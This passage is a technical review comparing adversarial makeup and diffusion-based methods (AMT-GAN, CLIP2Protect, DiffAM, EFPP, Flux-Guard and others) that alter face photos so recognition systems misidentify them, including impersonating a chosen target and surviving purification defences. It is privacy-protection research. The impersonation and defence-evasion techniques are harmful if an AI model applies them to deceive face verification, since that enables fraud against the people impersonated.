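Cycle consistency works poorly when the generator's output is adversarial. Hu and colleagues argue that $G$ is a neural network too, so it may fail to extract the right features from an adversarial image. If it does, the face it reconstructs differs from Anna's, and the cycle loss gives the generator misleading corrections.

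The attack loss and the cycle loss also conflict more directly, so $G$ can't fully satisfy both. The attack loss trains $G$ to make its outputs match Ben in both directions of makeup transfer. But the cycle loss trains it to reproduce Anna's untouched photograph on the return trip, and that photograph doesn't match Ben.

AMT-GAN resolves this with a second network, $H$, which Hu and colleagues call the regularization module. $H$ takes an adversarial face and tries to return the same face, with the same makeup, but without the part that misleads face recognition. One full cycle now has four steps:

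1. $G$ puts the reference makeup on Anna's face and makes the image match Ben.
2. $H$ removes the adversarial part, which leaves an ordinary picture of Anna in makeup.
3. $G$ takes the makeup off, using Anna's original photograph as the reference, and in doing so makes the image adversarial again.
4. $H$ cleans the image a second time, and the loss compares the result with the original.

If $C(x, y) = H(G(x, y))$ stands for one makeup transfer followed by one cleaning, the new cycle loss is

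$$L_{\text{reg}} = \| C(C(x, y),\, x) - x \|_1 + \| C(C(y, x),\, y) - y \|_1.$$

$H$ compresses the image and then rebuilds it, using blocks borrowed from networks that sharpen low-resolution pictures. To learn what to remove, it has its own identity loss, which is the attack loss in reverse. For each surrogate $M_k$, this loss contains the term

$$1 - \cos\big( M_k(x),\; M_k(H(G(x, y))) \big),$$

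which falls as the cleaned image becomes more similar to Anna. Wiping off the makeup might also lower this loss, so $H$ has to satisfy the makeup loss and the discriminators as well.

Hu and colleagues use $H$ only to train the generator, $G$. The finished tool consists of $G$ alone, and its output stays adversarial. $H$ resembles the purifiers that defend photo classifiers, which suggests that someone running a face recognition system could train a similar network to undo the makeup's effect.

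### The attack and makeup losses

The generator's attack loss averages over $K = 3$ surrogates and over both directions of makeup transfer:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{2K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ 2 - \cos\big(M_k(z), M_k(T(G(x, y)))\big) - \cos\big(M_k(z), M_k(T(G(y, x)))\big) \Big].$$

If the six similarities to Ben average 0.4, the loss is 0.6. With a fixed probability, $T$ randomly resizes the image or adds noise to it before the surrogates process it. Hu and colleagues expect these changes to weaken patterns that transfer poorly, so the generator has to find more robust ones.

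The makeup loss relies on histogram matching, an old image-editing technique that gives one region the same range of colors as another. Suppose three pixels on Anna's lips have red values of 120, 130 and 140, and three on the reference lips have 180, 190 and 220. Histogram matching changes Anna's values to 180, 190 and 220 in the same order, so her darkest pixel is still the darkest. Applying this to the lips, eye shadow and skin produces a rough picture of Anna in the new makeup, $HM(x, y)$. The generator then tries to stay close to it:

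$$L_{\text{make}} = \| G(x, y) - HM(x, y) \|_2 + \| G(y, x) - HM(y, x) \|_2.$$

The last term, $L_{\text{idt}}$, covers the case where the source and reference are the same photograph. There is no makeup to transfer, so $H(G(x, x))$ should equal $x$. This term compares the pixels and also uses LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look to people. With the realism term from the discriminators, the full loss is

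$$L_G = 10\, L_{\text{gan}} + 10\, L_{\text{reg}} + 5\, L_{\text{adv}} + 2\, L_{\text{make}} + 5\, L_{\text{idt}}.$$

AMT-GAN has two discriminators, one for the makeup style of the sources and one for the makeup style of the references. Each round of training starts with a random source and a random reference. Hu and colleagues update the discriminators first, then $G$, then $H$, and hold the other networks fixed each time. The training photographs come from the Makeup Transfer dataset, which has 1,115 faces without makeup and 2,719 with it.

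### TIP-IM, the main rival

The strongest competitor in the AMT-GAN tests was TIP-IM, a per-image attack that uses no makeup. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks*, also designed it to protect people's photographs. It lowers

$$L = D(x', z) - D(x', x),$$

where $D$ is the squared distance between two embeddings. This loss pulls the altered photograph towards the target and also pushes it away from its owner, whereas AMT-GAN's attack loss only pulls.

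In each of its 50 steps, TIP-IM tries a small change towards each of ten targets and keeps the change that makes the most progress. The perturbation budget is 12. An optional term keeps a batch of altered photographs statistically similar to real ones.

Yang and colleagues tested TIP-IM by searching for each altered photograph in a gallery that contained other pictures of its owner and of the ten targets. With ArcFace as the surrogate, the closest match was a target 97.2% of the time on ArcFace itself, but only 11.4% to 69.8% on five other models. Hiding the owner was easier. On those five models, the closest match was someone else for 70% to 85% of the photographs. The success rate of over 95% in the paper's abstract therefore applies only to models that the attacker can inspect.

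### Results on four recognisers

Hu and colleagues used the same four models as Yin and colleagues, again training against three and testing on the fourth. They altered 1,000 CelebA-HQ photographs, each of a different celebrity, and 332 LADN photographs of people without makeup. They divided the photographs into four groups and gave each group one target, so TIP-IM probably couldn't choose its target from ten people.

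The table shows the percentage of altered faces that matched the target at a nominal false-accept rate of 1%. TI-DIM is the per-image attack that CDA beat on photo classifiers.

| Photographs | Attack | IRSE50 | IR152 | FaceNet | MobileFace | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | None | 7.29 | 3.80 | 1.08 | 12.68 | 6.2 |
| CelebA-HQ | Adv-Makeup | 21.95 | 9.48 | 1.37 | 22.00 | 13.7 |
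| CelebA-HQ | TI-DIM | 63.63 | 36.17 | 15.30 | 57.12 | 43.1 |
| CelebA-HQ | TIP-IM | 54.40 | 37.23 | 40.74 | 48.72 | 45.3 |
| CelebA-HQ | AMT-GAN | 76.96 | 35.13 | 16.62 | 50.71 | 44.9 |
| LADN | None | 2.71 | 3.61 | 0.60 | 5.11 | 3.0 |
| LADN | Adv-Makeup | 29.64 | 10.03 | 0.97 | 22.38 | 15.8 |
| LADN | TI-DIM | 56.36 | 34.18 | 22.11 | 48.30 | 40.2 |
| LADN | TIP-IM | 65.89 | 43.57 | 63.50 | 46.48 | 54.9 |
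| LADN | AMT-GAN | 89.64 | 49.12 | 32.13 | 72.43 | 60.8 |

On CelebA-HQ, AMT-GAN leads only on IRSE50. TIP-IM fools FaceNet more than twice as often, TI-DIM does better on MobileFace, and both methods are slightly ahead on IR152. AMT-GAN and TIP-IM are practically tied when averaged over the four models. On LADN, AMT-GAN leads on three of the four models and by 6 points on average, but TIP-IM still fools FaceNet about twice as often. AMT-GAN may do better on LADN because its photographs show bare faces from the front, which are easier to apply makeup to than the more varied portraits in CelebA-HQ.

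AMT-GAN's high scores on IRSE50 and MobileFace may partly reflect the choice of models. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) retested AMT-GAN in *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection*, taking their copies of these two models from the same code library and the other two from different libraries. When one of the pair is the victim, the other is always among the surrogates. FaceNet, whose architecture differs from the rest, is the hardest model for AMT-GAN to fool in the original test.

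The attack's average success rates stayed about the same across ten randomly chosen makeup reference photographs, so a user can pick whichever style they like.

### Commercial services

Hu and colleagues also submitted altered photographs to the services Face++ and Aliyun, which return a confidence score that two faces belong to the same person. AMT-GAN led narrowly on Face++, averaging 64.58 to the runner-up TIP-IM's 61.99. Its lead was much larger on Aliyun, where it averaged 53.53 and the runner-up, TI-DIM, averaged 32.37.

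A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a match. According to Lyu and colleagues, Face++ recommends a threshold of 69.10 and Aliyun 69.00, and AMT-GAN's average score is below both. Some photographs may well have passed the thresholds, but the averages don't show how many.

### How the pictures look

Hu and colleagues compared image quality using three measures. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much a set of altered images differs statistically from a set of real ones, so lower is better. Higher is better for the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and SSIM. AMT-GAN's generator follows the design of PSGAN, an ordinary makeup-transfer network.

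| Method | FID | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Makeup | 4.2 | 34.5 | 0.985 |
| TIP-IM | 38.7 | 33.2 | 0.921 |
| PSGAN (no attack) | 27.7 | 18.1 | 0.804 |
| AMT-GAN without $H$ | 37.5 | 19.3 | 0.781 |
| AMT-GAN | 34.4 | 19.5 | 0.787 |

AMT-GAN's PSNR corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 27 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with about 6 for TIP-IM. AMT-GAN still has a slightly better FID, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence that well-arranged changes can look more natural than small ones. PSGAN, which adds makeup without trying to fool face recognition, also has a low PSNR and SSIM, so these two measures mostly reflect the added makeup. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that FID, PSNR and SSIM aren't well suited to makeup transfer, and they didn't ask people to judge the pictures.

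Adv-Makeup scores best on every measure because it leaves most of the face unchanged. Hu and colleagues point out that it also produces sharp edges around the eyes, which barely affect these averaged scores.

$H$ improves the image-quality scores only modestly. Making PSGAN's design adversarial without $H$ raises FID from 27.7 to 37.5, and adding $H$ lowers it to 34.4, undoing about a third of the increase. PSNR and SSIM hardly change. The benefit is clearer in the example pictures, where some faces generated without $H$ have false shadows, distorted features or misplaced makeup. Hu and colleagues give no success rates for the version without $H$, so the effect of $H$ on the attack is unknown.

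The AMT-GAN paper reports that the generated makeup fools face recognition less effectively and looks worse on men's faces than on women's, which it attributes to the gender imbalance in the makeup photographs used for training. It also reports that AMT-GAN sometimes shifts facial features slightly out of place, a problem that ordinary makeup transfer shares.

### 3DAM-GAN: makeup on a 3D face

A reference photograph may show the face at an angle, in shadow or partly behind a hand, and a generator that works on flat images can copy these flaws along with the makeup. Lyu and colleagues designed 3DAM-GAN to avoid this by moving the makeup between 3D models of the two faces.

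The system first estimates the 3D shape of each face and unwraps its surface into a flat map, much as a globe becomes a world map. The left eyelid, for example, is then in the same place on every map, whatever the face's pose or expression. The generator transfers makeup from one map to the other, and software wraps the result back onto the source face.

Faces are roughly symmetrical, so 3DAM-GAN can repair a hidden cheek using the visible one. A small network estimates how reliable each part of the reference map is, as a number $M$ between 0 and 1, and blends the reference features $F$ with their mirror image $F_{\text{mirror}}$:

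$$\hat{F} = M F + (1 - M) F_{\text{mirror}}.$$

Suppose a hand covers the left cheek. If a feature is 2 there and 6 on the right cheek, and $M$ is 0.1 on the left, the repaired value on the left is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.6. The makeup loss uses the same method when the reference face turns more than 5 degrees to the side, taking its colors from a repaired map that combines both halves.

3DAM-GAN has no cycle term in its loss, so it also avoids the conflict that AMT-GAN needed $H$ to resolve. It preserves the source face by keeping the 3D shape fixed and penalising large differences between the VGG-16 features of the original and altered maps. The attack loss again averages over three surrogates, but without random resizing or noise.

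Its FID was 26.8 and its SSIM was 0.91, compared with 28.2 and 0.82 for AMT-GAN in the same test. FID rose to 31.5 without the repair step and to 35.6 without the makeup loss on the unwrapped map.

### Two tests that disagree

Lyu and colleagues tested the attacks on the same four models, using the same thresholds as Yin and colleagues, and averaged the results over five targets. The next table compares their average success rates over the four models on CelebA-HQ with those of Hu and colleagues.

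| Attack | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Adv-Makeup | 13.7 | 40.7 |
| TI-DIM | 43.1 | 29.3 |
| TIP-IM | 45.3 | 9.2 |
| AMT-GAN | 44.9 | 52.1 |
| 3DAM-GAN | – | 67.0 |

3DAM-GAN has the highest average in the newer test, although Adv-Makeup beats it on MobileFace, 70.2% to 57.2%. At a stricter false-accept rate of 0.1%, 3DAM-GAN's average falls to 36.1% and AMT-GAN's to 23.9%.

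The tests disagree on much more than which attack works best. TIP-IM falls from joint first place to barely better than no attack, while Adv-Makeup's success rate triples. TIP-IM may have done worse partly because Lyu and colleagues ran the iterative attacks for only 10 steps, whereas Yang and colleagues had used 50 for TIP-IM. The number of steps can't explain the change for Adv-Makeup, which needs no iterative steps once its generator is trained.

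The choice of targets and photographs probably matters too. On LADN, 26.6% of the unaltered photographs already matched the target on IRSE50 in the newer test, compared with 2.7% in the older one. The newer test's 96.5% success rate for AMT-GAN on this dataset and model therefore includes many faces that may have needed no attack. The threshold also affects the result. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) found that the success rate of their AMT-GAN reproduction fell from 30.2% to 14.1% when they recalibrated the thresholds for the images they were testing.

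The generators are clearly faster. Lyu and colleagues measured 0.07 seconds per image for Adv-Makeup, 0.14 for AMT-GAN and 0.26 for 3DAM-GAN. TIP-IM took 6.23 seconds, even with only 10 steps.

### Does the makeup hide the owner?

An altered photograph of Anna could match Ben and still match Anna. Someone who wants privacy cares more about avoiding the match with herself, but AMT-GAN's published success rates count only matches with the target. Lyu and colleagues therefore also compared altered photographs with different pictures of the same person. The table shows the percentage of CelebA-HQ photographs that no longer matched the person in them, again at a nominal false-accept rate of 1%.

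| Attack | IRSE50 | IR152 | FaceNet | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| TIP-IM | 10.5 | 14.1 | 12.3 | 17.3 |
| AMT-GAN | 35.3 | 38.3 | 44.0 | 43.2 |
| 3DAM-GAN | 60.4 | 67.3 | 82.1 | 58.7 |

With AMT-GAN's makeup, 56% to 65% of the photographs still matched their owner, and on LFW 68% to 81% did. By this measure, AMT-GAN offers weak protection even against the kind of model it was built to fool. 3DAM-GAN does considerably better, but still leaves roughly a fifth to two fifths of CelebA-HQ photographs identifiable. Unlike TIP-IM's attack loss, neither generator's has a term that pushes the face away from its owner, so adding one would be an obvious thing to try.

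Results are more favourable in searches of a large gallery, because the person photographed avoids identification if anyone else is a closer match. In a gallery of all 30,000 CelebA-HQ photographs, the closest match was a different person for 72% to 80% of AMT-GAN's images and 96% to 98% of 3DAM-GAN's. The rate was already 13% to 37% for unaltered photographs.

Lyu and colleagues also printed altered photographs and photographed the prints, using five pairs of pictures. On IRSE50, the average similarity between 3DAM-GAN's images and another picture of the owner was 0.34, still above the match threshold of 0.241, but it was below the threshold on the other three models. AMT-GAN's average stayed above the threshold on both IRSE50 and FaceNet. The test shows how the effect survives printing, but nobody wore the makeup, whereas Yin and colleagues' volunteers wore their printed eye shadow.

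3DAM-GAN was trained on the same makeup photographs as AMT-GAN, and its pictures of women also look better. Lyu and colleagues add that many people, including many men in some cultures, don't want to appear in makeup. Later systems that use text prompts or diffusion models give users other ways to choose a style, but they often still add visible makeup. Lyu and colleagues suggest changing the lighting on the face instead.

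## Makeup from text prompts and diffusion models

AMT-GAN's generator has to learn from a few thousand makeup photographs both how to produce a believable face in makeup and how to fool face recognition. Later systems start from a large network that can already produce realistic faces, so they only have to add the attack.

DiffAM fine-tunes the network once and can then alter any photograph in under a second. The other systems described here run a new optimisation for every photograph. They take much longer on each one, but they need no retraining for a new target identity.

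### Searching among realistic faces

A pretrained face generator turns a latent code, which is a list of numbers, into a picture of a face. Changing the code changes features such as eye color or eyebrow thickness. In a latent search, the attacker adjusts the code by gradient descent until the resulting face fools the surrogate. The candidates tend to look realistic because they all come from the face generator.

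Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, used latent search to design patches that cover part of an attacker's face. They had first optimised the patch's pixels directly and found two problems. The patches transferred much better when the optimisation started from the target's face instead of the attacker's, and transfer rose and then fell as the perturbation budget increased. A larger budget allows every patch that a smaller one does, so the optimisation was evidently overfitting to the surrogate.

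Their remedy is to fill the patch with part of a generated face. If $h(s)$ is the face that the generator makes from the code $s$, and the mask $M$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the altered photograph is

$$x' = (1 - M) \circ x + M \circ h(s).$$

The attack starts from a random code and changes only $s$. For impersonation, it brings the embedding of $x'$ closer to the target's.

Xiao and colleagues expected different face recognition models to respond similarly to facial features, even if their responses to arbitrary patterns differ. In their tests on LFW and CelebA-HQ, the gap between the surrogate's response and the victim's shrank greatly, and the generator's patches transferred better than directly optimised ones. The generator has to be flexible enough to produce a patch that fools the surrogate, but restricted enough to rule out patterns that fool only the surrogate. Each patch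 needs its own search, but the generator never changes.

### CLIP2Protect: describing the makeup in words

*CLIP2Protect* (Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar, 2023) extended latent search to the whole face. The user types a makeup style, such as "red lipstick", and doesn't need a reference photograph.

CLIP2Protect first needs a code from which StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on face photographs, can reproduce the user's own photograph. Finding this code is called inversion. A second network estimates the code, but the estimate alone isn't good enough. In one example, the commercial service Face++ gave the reconstruction a similarity score of only 62.38 with the original. CLIP2Protect therefore keeps the code fixed and fine-tunes StyleGAN2 on that one photograph for 450 steps, which raised the score in the example to 98.96.

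A search of 50 steps then changes the code to lower

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + 0.5\, L_{\text{clip}} + 0.01\, L_{\text{latent}}.$$

The attack loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered photograph's similarity to the original minus its similarity to the target, averaged over the surrogates. Minimizing it, like minimizing TIP-IM's loss, makes the face less similar to the original as well as more similar to the target. If Anna's altered photograph has a similarity of 0.4 to Ben's and 0.3 to her original, the loss is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

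The makeup loss relies on CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI that turn pictures and text into vectors in a shared space. CLIP2Protect computes the change from the vector for "face" to the vector for the makeup prompt, $\Delta T$, and the change from the original photograph to the altered one, $\Delta I$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{clip}} = 1 - \cos(\Delta I, \Delta T).$$

The loss falls when the image changes in the same direction as the text. Comparing the altered image directly with the prompt would have shifted the whole image towards the makeup style, not just the lips.

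The last term, $L_{\text{latent}}$, measures how far the code has moved from its starting value. StyleGAN2's code has 18 layers. The early ones control pose and face shape, and the later ones control finer details such as makeup, so the search changes only layers 8 to 18. Changing all 18 layers fools face recognition more often, but the person may no longer look like themselves.

The weight on $L_{\text{latent}}$ has a very large effect on both the success rate and the quality of the picture (a lower FID is better):

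| Weight | Success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31.2% | 11.6 |
| 0.05 | 57.4% | 25.2 |
| 0.01 | 76.2% | 27.8 |
| 0.005 | 83.8% | 30.1 |
| 0 | 93.6% | 43.2 |

The same method can succeed on less than a third of photographs or on nearly all of them, depending on how much its designers let it degrade the image. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of image quality.

Shamshad and colleagues tested CLIP2Protect on the photographs, targets and four face models from the AMT-GAN experiments, holding out each model in turn. Averaged over both datasets and all four models, 64.9% of the faces altered by CLIP2Protect matched the target, compared with 52.8% for AMT-GAN and 50.1% for TIP-IM. TIP-IM did better than CLIP2Protect on FaceNet with the LADN photographs, 63.5% to 47.9%.

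They also searched for altered LFW photographs in a gallery of 500 people plus the four targets. The closest match was someone other than the owner for 82.2% of the photographs, but it was the intended target for only 23.4%. Making a photograph pass the threshold for the target is evidently much easier than making the target its closest match. TIP-IM hid the owner nearly as often, for 77.8% of the photographs.

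The choice of makeup prompt had little effect on the attack's success rate, which ranged from 74.1% to 79.2% across five prompts. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since every photograph requires a search and its own fine-tuned copy of StyleGAN2. Shamshad and colleagues list this as a limitation.

*Makeup-Guided Facial Privacy Protection via Untrained Neural Network Priors*, a follow-up by the same group (Shamshad et al.), replaces StyleGAN2 with an untrained network optimised for each picture. It uses no makeup dataset, which avoids the shortage of men's faces that weakened AMT-GAN. It also extends the method to video.

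### DiffAM: removing makeup to learn how to add it

Words describe makeup only roughly. "Purple eyeshadow", for example, doesn't specify the shade, extent or heaviness. *DiffAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) therefore returned to reference photographs, but used text for the easier task of removing makeup.

DiffAM uses diffusion models, which turn noise into pictures by removing the noise a little at a time. To edit a real photograph, DiffAM first runs this process in reverse to find a noisy version that the model would turn back into the same photograph. This step is the counterpart of inversion in CLIP2Protect. DiffAM then fine-tunes the model to turn that noisy version into an edited photograph instead.

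In the first stage, DiffAM fine-tunes a diffusion model on 200 photographs of people in makeup. The loss moves each picture in the CLIP direction from "face with makeup" to "face without makeup", and extra terms preserve the person's identity and the look of the picture. For a reference photograph $y$, this produces a bare-faced version $\hat{y}$. Ideally the two pictures differ only in the makeup, so the difference between their CLIP vectors describes that makeup more precisely than a prompt could:

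$$\Delta I_{\text{ref}} = E(y) - E(\hat{y}),$$

where $E$ is CLIP's image network.

The second stage fine-tunes another diffusion model on 200 CelebA-HQ photographs to add the makeup and fool the surrogates. Its makeup loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{dir}} = 1 - \cos\big(E(x') - E(x),\; \Delta I_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad L_{\text{px}} = \| x' - HM(x', y) \|.$$

The cosine doesn't depend on the length of a vector, so $L_{\text{dir}}$ can't distinguish a faint version of the right makeup from a heavy one. $L_{\text{px}}$ sets the strength and the color, using the same histogram matching as AMT-GAN. The attack loss is the usual impersonation loss, averaged over the surrogates. A visual loss penalises differences from the original photograph, measured in pixels and by LPIPS, the neural estimate of visible difference that AMT-GAN also uses. The full loss is a weighted sum of all four.

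Sun and colleagues also add much less noise than a diffusion model can handle. These models form the overall layout of a picture early and details such as makeup late, so DiffAM only needs the last part of the process. Using 60 time steps gave an FID of 26.1, compared with 32.5 for 100 steps and 47.3 for 200. Removing $L_{\text{dir}}$ raised the 60-step FID to 33.7.

After fine-tuning, the same network can process any photograph, but only for one target. It may also be limited to one makeup style, because the reference photograph affects the loss but apparently isn't an input to the network. AMT-GAN, by contrast, accepts a new reference each time.

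For the held-out tests, Sun and colleagues again trained against three face models and tested on the fourth. They averaged DiffAM's results over five makeup references and used different photographs of the targets for training and testing. These are the published success rates in percent:

| Photographs | Attack | IRSE50 | IR152 | FaceNet | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | CLIP2Protect | 81.10 | 48.42 | 41.72 | 75.26 |
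| CelebA-HQ | DiffAM | 92.00 | 63.13 | 64.67 | 83.35 |
| LADN | CLIP2Protect | 91.57 | 53.31 | 47.91 | 79.94 |
| LADN | DiffAM | 95.66 | 66.75 | 65.44 | 92.04 |

DiffAM's average success rate is 77.9%, 13 points higher than CLIP2Protect's. The largest gains are on FaceNet, the model that AMT-GAN fooled least often. Later measurements under more realistic conditions give lower success rates for DiffAM.

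DiffAM's altered faces had an average similarity score to the target of about 70 on the commercial service Face++ and 50 on Aliyun, another commercial service. Lyu and colleagues cite thresholds of roughly 69 for both, so a typical DiffAM picture is borderline on Face++ and falls well short on Aliyun. Sun and colleagues say that DiffAM, unlike other makeup methods, works on men's faces, but they support this with example pictures and give no separate success rates for men and women.

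### When the diffusion model cleans the photograph

A diffusion model can remove a small adversarial change along with the noise, as the DiffPure defence shows. GANs don't have this problem. DiffProtect, an earlier system that searches the latent space of a frozen diffusion model, reached an average success rate of only 51.1%, about the same as TIP-IM.

*Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (Salar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes DiffProtect's poor result partly to this effect. DiffAM changes the diffusion model's weights, so it can presumably learn to keep the adversarial change. Salar and colleagues keep the weights frozen and change another input instead.

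Their method, which later comparisons list as EFPP, uses Stable Diffusion, a model that normally takes a text prompt. When there is no prompt, Stable Diffusion uses a fixed vector that stands for empty text. EFPP replaces it with a vector $e_t$ learned for each denoising step $t$ and each photograph. During inversion, the software records the sequence of increasingly noisy latent codes $w_0, w_1, w_2, \dots$ that lead away from the photograph. It then adjusts each vector to minimise

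$$\| w_{t-1} - \bar{w}_{t-1}(e_t) \|_2^2,$$

where $\bar{w}_{t-1}(e_t)$ is the code that the model reaches when it denoises with that vector. The vectors make the model reproduce the fine detail of this particular photograph instead of smoothing it. In the experiments, they also helped adversarial detail survive.

With these vectors fixed, EFPP changes the noisy code over 35 steps. One loss term moves the face towards the target. Another keeps the model's self-attention maps, which record how it relates parts of the picture to each other, close to those for the original photograph. Without this term, EFPP fools face recognition more often, but the face starts to look like the target.

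Salar and colleagues also tried a more direct way to stop the cleaning, which was to adjust the code at every denoising step. On MobileFace, this raised the success rate slightly, from 91.6% to 93.4%, but it also raised FID from 12.7 to 15.7 and the time per photograph from 15 to 23 seconds. The learned vectors therefore preserve slightly less of the attack but do less damage to the picture.

The next table compares the methods' success rates and image quality, averaged over CelebA-HQ and LADN. Higher PSNR and SSIM mean the image is closer to the original.

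| Method | Success rate | FID | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMT-GAN | 52.8% | 34.4 | 19.5 | 0.787 |
| CLIP2Protect | 64.9% | 37.1 | 19.4 | 0.603 |
| DiffProtect | 51.1% | 28.3 | 24.2 | 0.879 |
| DiffAM | 77.9% | 26.1 | 20.5 | 0.886 |
| EFPP | 79.2% | 15.3 | 27.7 | 0.839 |

EFPP beats DiffAM by little more than a point, and DiffAM does better on FaceNet with both sets of photographs. The difference in image quality is much larger. EFPP adds no makeup, so its PSNR corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with 24 for DiffAM. However, DiffAM has the better SSIM.

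Shamshad and colleagues report an FID of 26.6 for CLIP2Protect, which is better than AMT-GAN's, but the 37.1 in the table, which others measured, is worse.

Blurring EFPP's pictures with a 7 by 7 filter lowered its success rates by only 1 to 3 points. Salar and colleagues present this as a test against an adversary who adapts to the protection, but blurring is a milder countermeasure than a network trained to undo the changes.

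They also raise an ethical objection to impersonating real people. If Anna's photographs match Ben, someone may mistake Anna for Ben, who never agreed to this. In a separate test, they used a computer-generated face as the target and added a term that pushes the picture away from its owner. On the four held-out models, 85% to 90% of EFPP's pictures no longer matched the owner, compared with 63% to 94% for CLIP2Protect. Using this term without a target distorted the faces more.

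### A stranger's face that still matches the owner

*SIDeR* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar search for the opposite purpose. It replaces a face with one that people don't recognise but that face recognition still matches to the owner. It is meant for cases where the recognition system is trusted, such as a bank verifying its customers, and the danger comes from people who might see the stored photograph.

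The attack loss is the usual impersonation loss with the owner as the target. SIDeR starts from a noisy version of the photograph in Stable Diffusion's latent space and adjusts it using momentum, changing only the face. A text prompt guides the new appearance. In the experiments, one model captioned each photograph and GPT-4 refined the caption into the prompt, but a user could write any prompt.

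Another set of networks hides the original photograph inside the new one, so that someone with the right password can recover it almost perfectly. A wrong password reveals a decoy, a second invented face that also matches the owner. SIDeR therefore has to run its search twice for each photograph.

Bao and colleagues report success rates of up to 99% for SIDeR on models left out of the search, but its average must be close to 80%, since they put it about 28 points above the strongest noise-based attack, which averaged 51.6%. Even this average isn't comparable with DiffAM's or EFPP's figures, because SIDeR succeeds when the picture still matches its owner, which is the outcome that someone hiding from face recognition wants to avoid.

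### Flux-Guard and the move away from makeup

Salar and colleagues gave up makeup partly because stronger protection often requires more of it, either across the whole face or more heavily in one area. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flux-Guard* that pictures altered with makeup methods transfer poorly to face models that the attacker can't inspect, and that some styles are so conspicuous that they draw attention to the wearer.

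The complaint about conspicuous styles is hard to dispute, but their own results give less support to the complaint about transfer. In their tests, DiffAM averaged 75.9% on CelebA-HQ, well above DiffProtect (58.5%) and Adv-Diffusion (56.8%), two diffusion methods that add no makeup.

*Machine Pareidolia* (2026) protects faces by editing their emotional expression rather than adding makeup. *MASQUE* uses makeup but confines it to part of the face. Its users describe the style in words and need neither a reference photograph nor a target identity.

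Flux-Guard combines the attack with whatever edit the user wants. Wang and colleagues point out that people increasingly edit portraits with AI before posting them, and that ordinary editing tools usually leave the face recognisable to software.

The underlying model is FLUX.1, an openly available image generator whose weights stay frozen. FLUX.1 turns noise into a picture by predicting a velocity at each step, which is the direction in which the latent code should move. Flux-Guard first runs this process in reverse for the original photograph and stores the velocities $u$. It then generates the edited picture in 25 steps:

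1. For the first five steps, it reuses internal values from the original photograph to preserve the structure of the face.
2. Up to step 20, it makes the edit. A mask $M$ marks the region to change, such as the hair. Inside the region, the code follows the velocity $v$ for the new prompt, and elsewhere it follows the stored one: $\hat{v} = M v + (1 - M) u$.
3. In each of the last five steps, it makes ten gradient updates to the code to bring the face closer to the target.

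The updates in the last five steps lower $\omega L_{\text{id}} + 0.5\, L_{\text{perc}}$. The first term is the impersonation loss over three surrogates, and the second measures how much the attack has changed the VGG features of the edited picture. The weight $\omega$ depends on this visible distortion $p$:

$$\omega = 0.05 + \frac{0.95}{1 + e^{20(p - 0.3)}}.$$

If the distortion is 0.1, $\omega$ is about 0.98 and the attack runs at nearly full strength. The weight falls to 0.53 at a distortion of 0.3 and to 0.07 at 0.5. This adjusts the attack to roughly what each photograph can tolerate, whereas AMT-GAN and DiffAM apply the same weights to every face. Without the adaptive weight, the success rate on FaceNet fell from 62.9% to 46.5%.

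The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the four held-out models. The last column gives the share of CelebA-HQ photographs for which the target was the closest match in a gallery of 500 people and four targets.

| Method | CelebA-HQ | LADN | Target is closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP2Protect | 61.9 | 50.6 | 21.4 |
| DiffAM | 75.9 | 70.2 | 33.0 |
| EFPP | 78.2 | 73.5 | 42.6 |
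| Flux-Guard | 86.5 | 75.6 | 58.5 |

Flux-Guard leads in every column, but the LADN result needs some caution. The earlier papers report averages of 80.0% for DiffAM and 81.5% for EFPP on LADN, both higher than Flux-Guard's 75.6%. Flux-Guard comes first only because its rivals scored lower in this test than in their own. (One of its own scores is also uncertain: the paper gives 98.5% for IRSE50 on CelebA-HQ in one place and 95.8% in another.)

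Most of its lead in the gallery search comes from MobileFace, where the target was the closest match for 82.4% of photographs, compared with 41.2% for EFPP. On FaceNet, the hardest model to fool, the figures were 26.3% and 23.6%.

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the protection with blurring, JPEG compression and DiffPure. After each of these, Flux-Guard still had the highest success rate of the methods they compared. DiffPure didn't defeat it, which is encouraging for users because DiffPure removes perturbations much more thoroughly than blurring does.

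Flux-Guard's pictures are about as good as those of other diffusion methods. It has an FID of 25.2 and a PSNR of 24.7, compared with 25.7 and 22.6 for EFPP in the same test. EFPP had an FID of 15.3 in the tests by Salar and colleagues, so scores from different papers shouldn't be ranked together. Edits that the user asked for also lower Flux-Guard's PSNR.

The four edits in Flux-Guard's main visual comparison also all include makeup: purple-red hair with lipstick, glasses with lipstick, closed eyes with lipstick, and pink eyeshadow with pink lips. These examples don't show how well Flux-Guard would protect someone who wants no makeup.

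### One network or one search per photograph

Salar and colleagues measured most of the running times below on a single high-end consumer graphics card. There are no comparable times for SIDeR or Flux-Guard.

| Method | Work for each photograph | Time | For a new target | The user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMT-GAN | One forward pass | Under 1 s | Retrain | A reference photograph |
| DiffAM | One run of a fine-tuned model | Under 1 s | Fine-tune again | A reference photograph |
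| CLIP2Protect | Fine-tuning and a search | About 30 s | No training | A makeup prompt |
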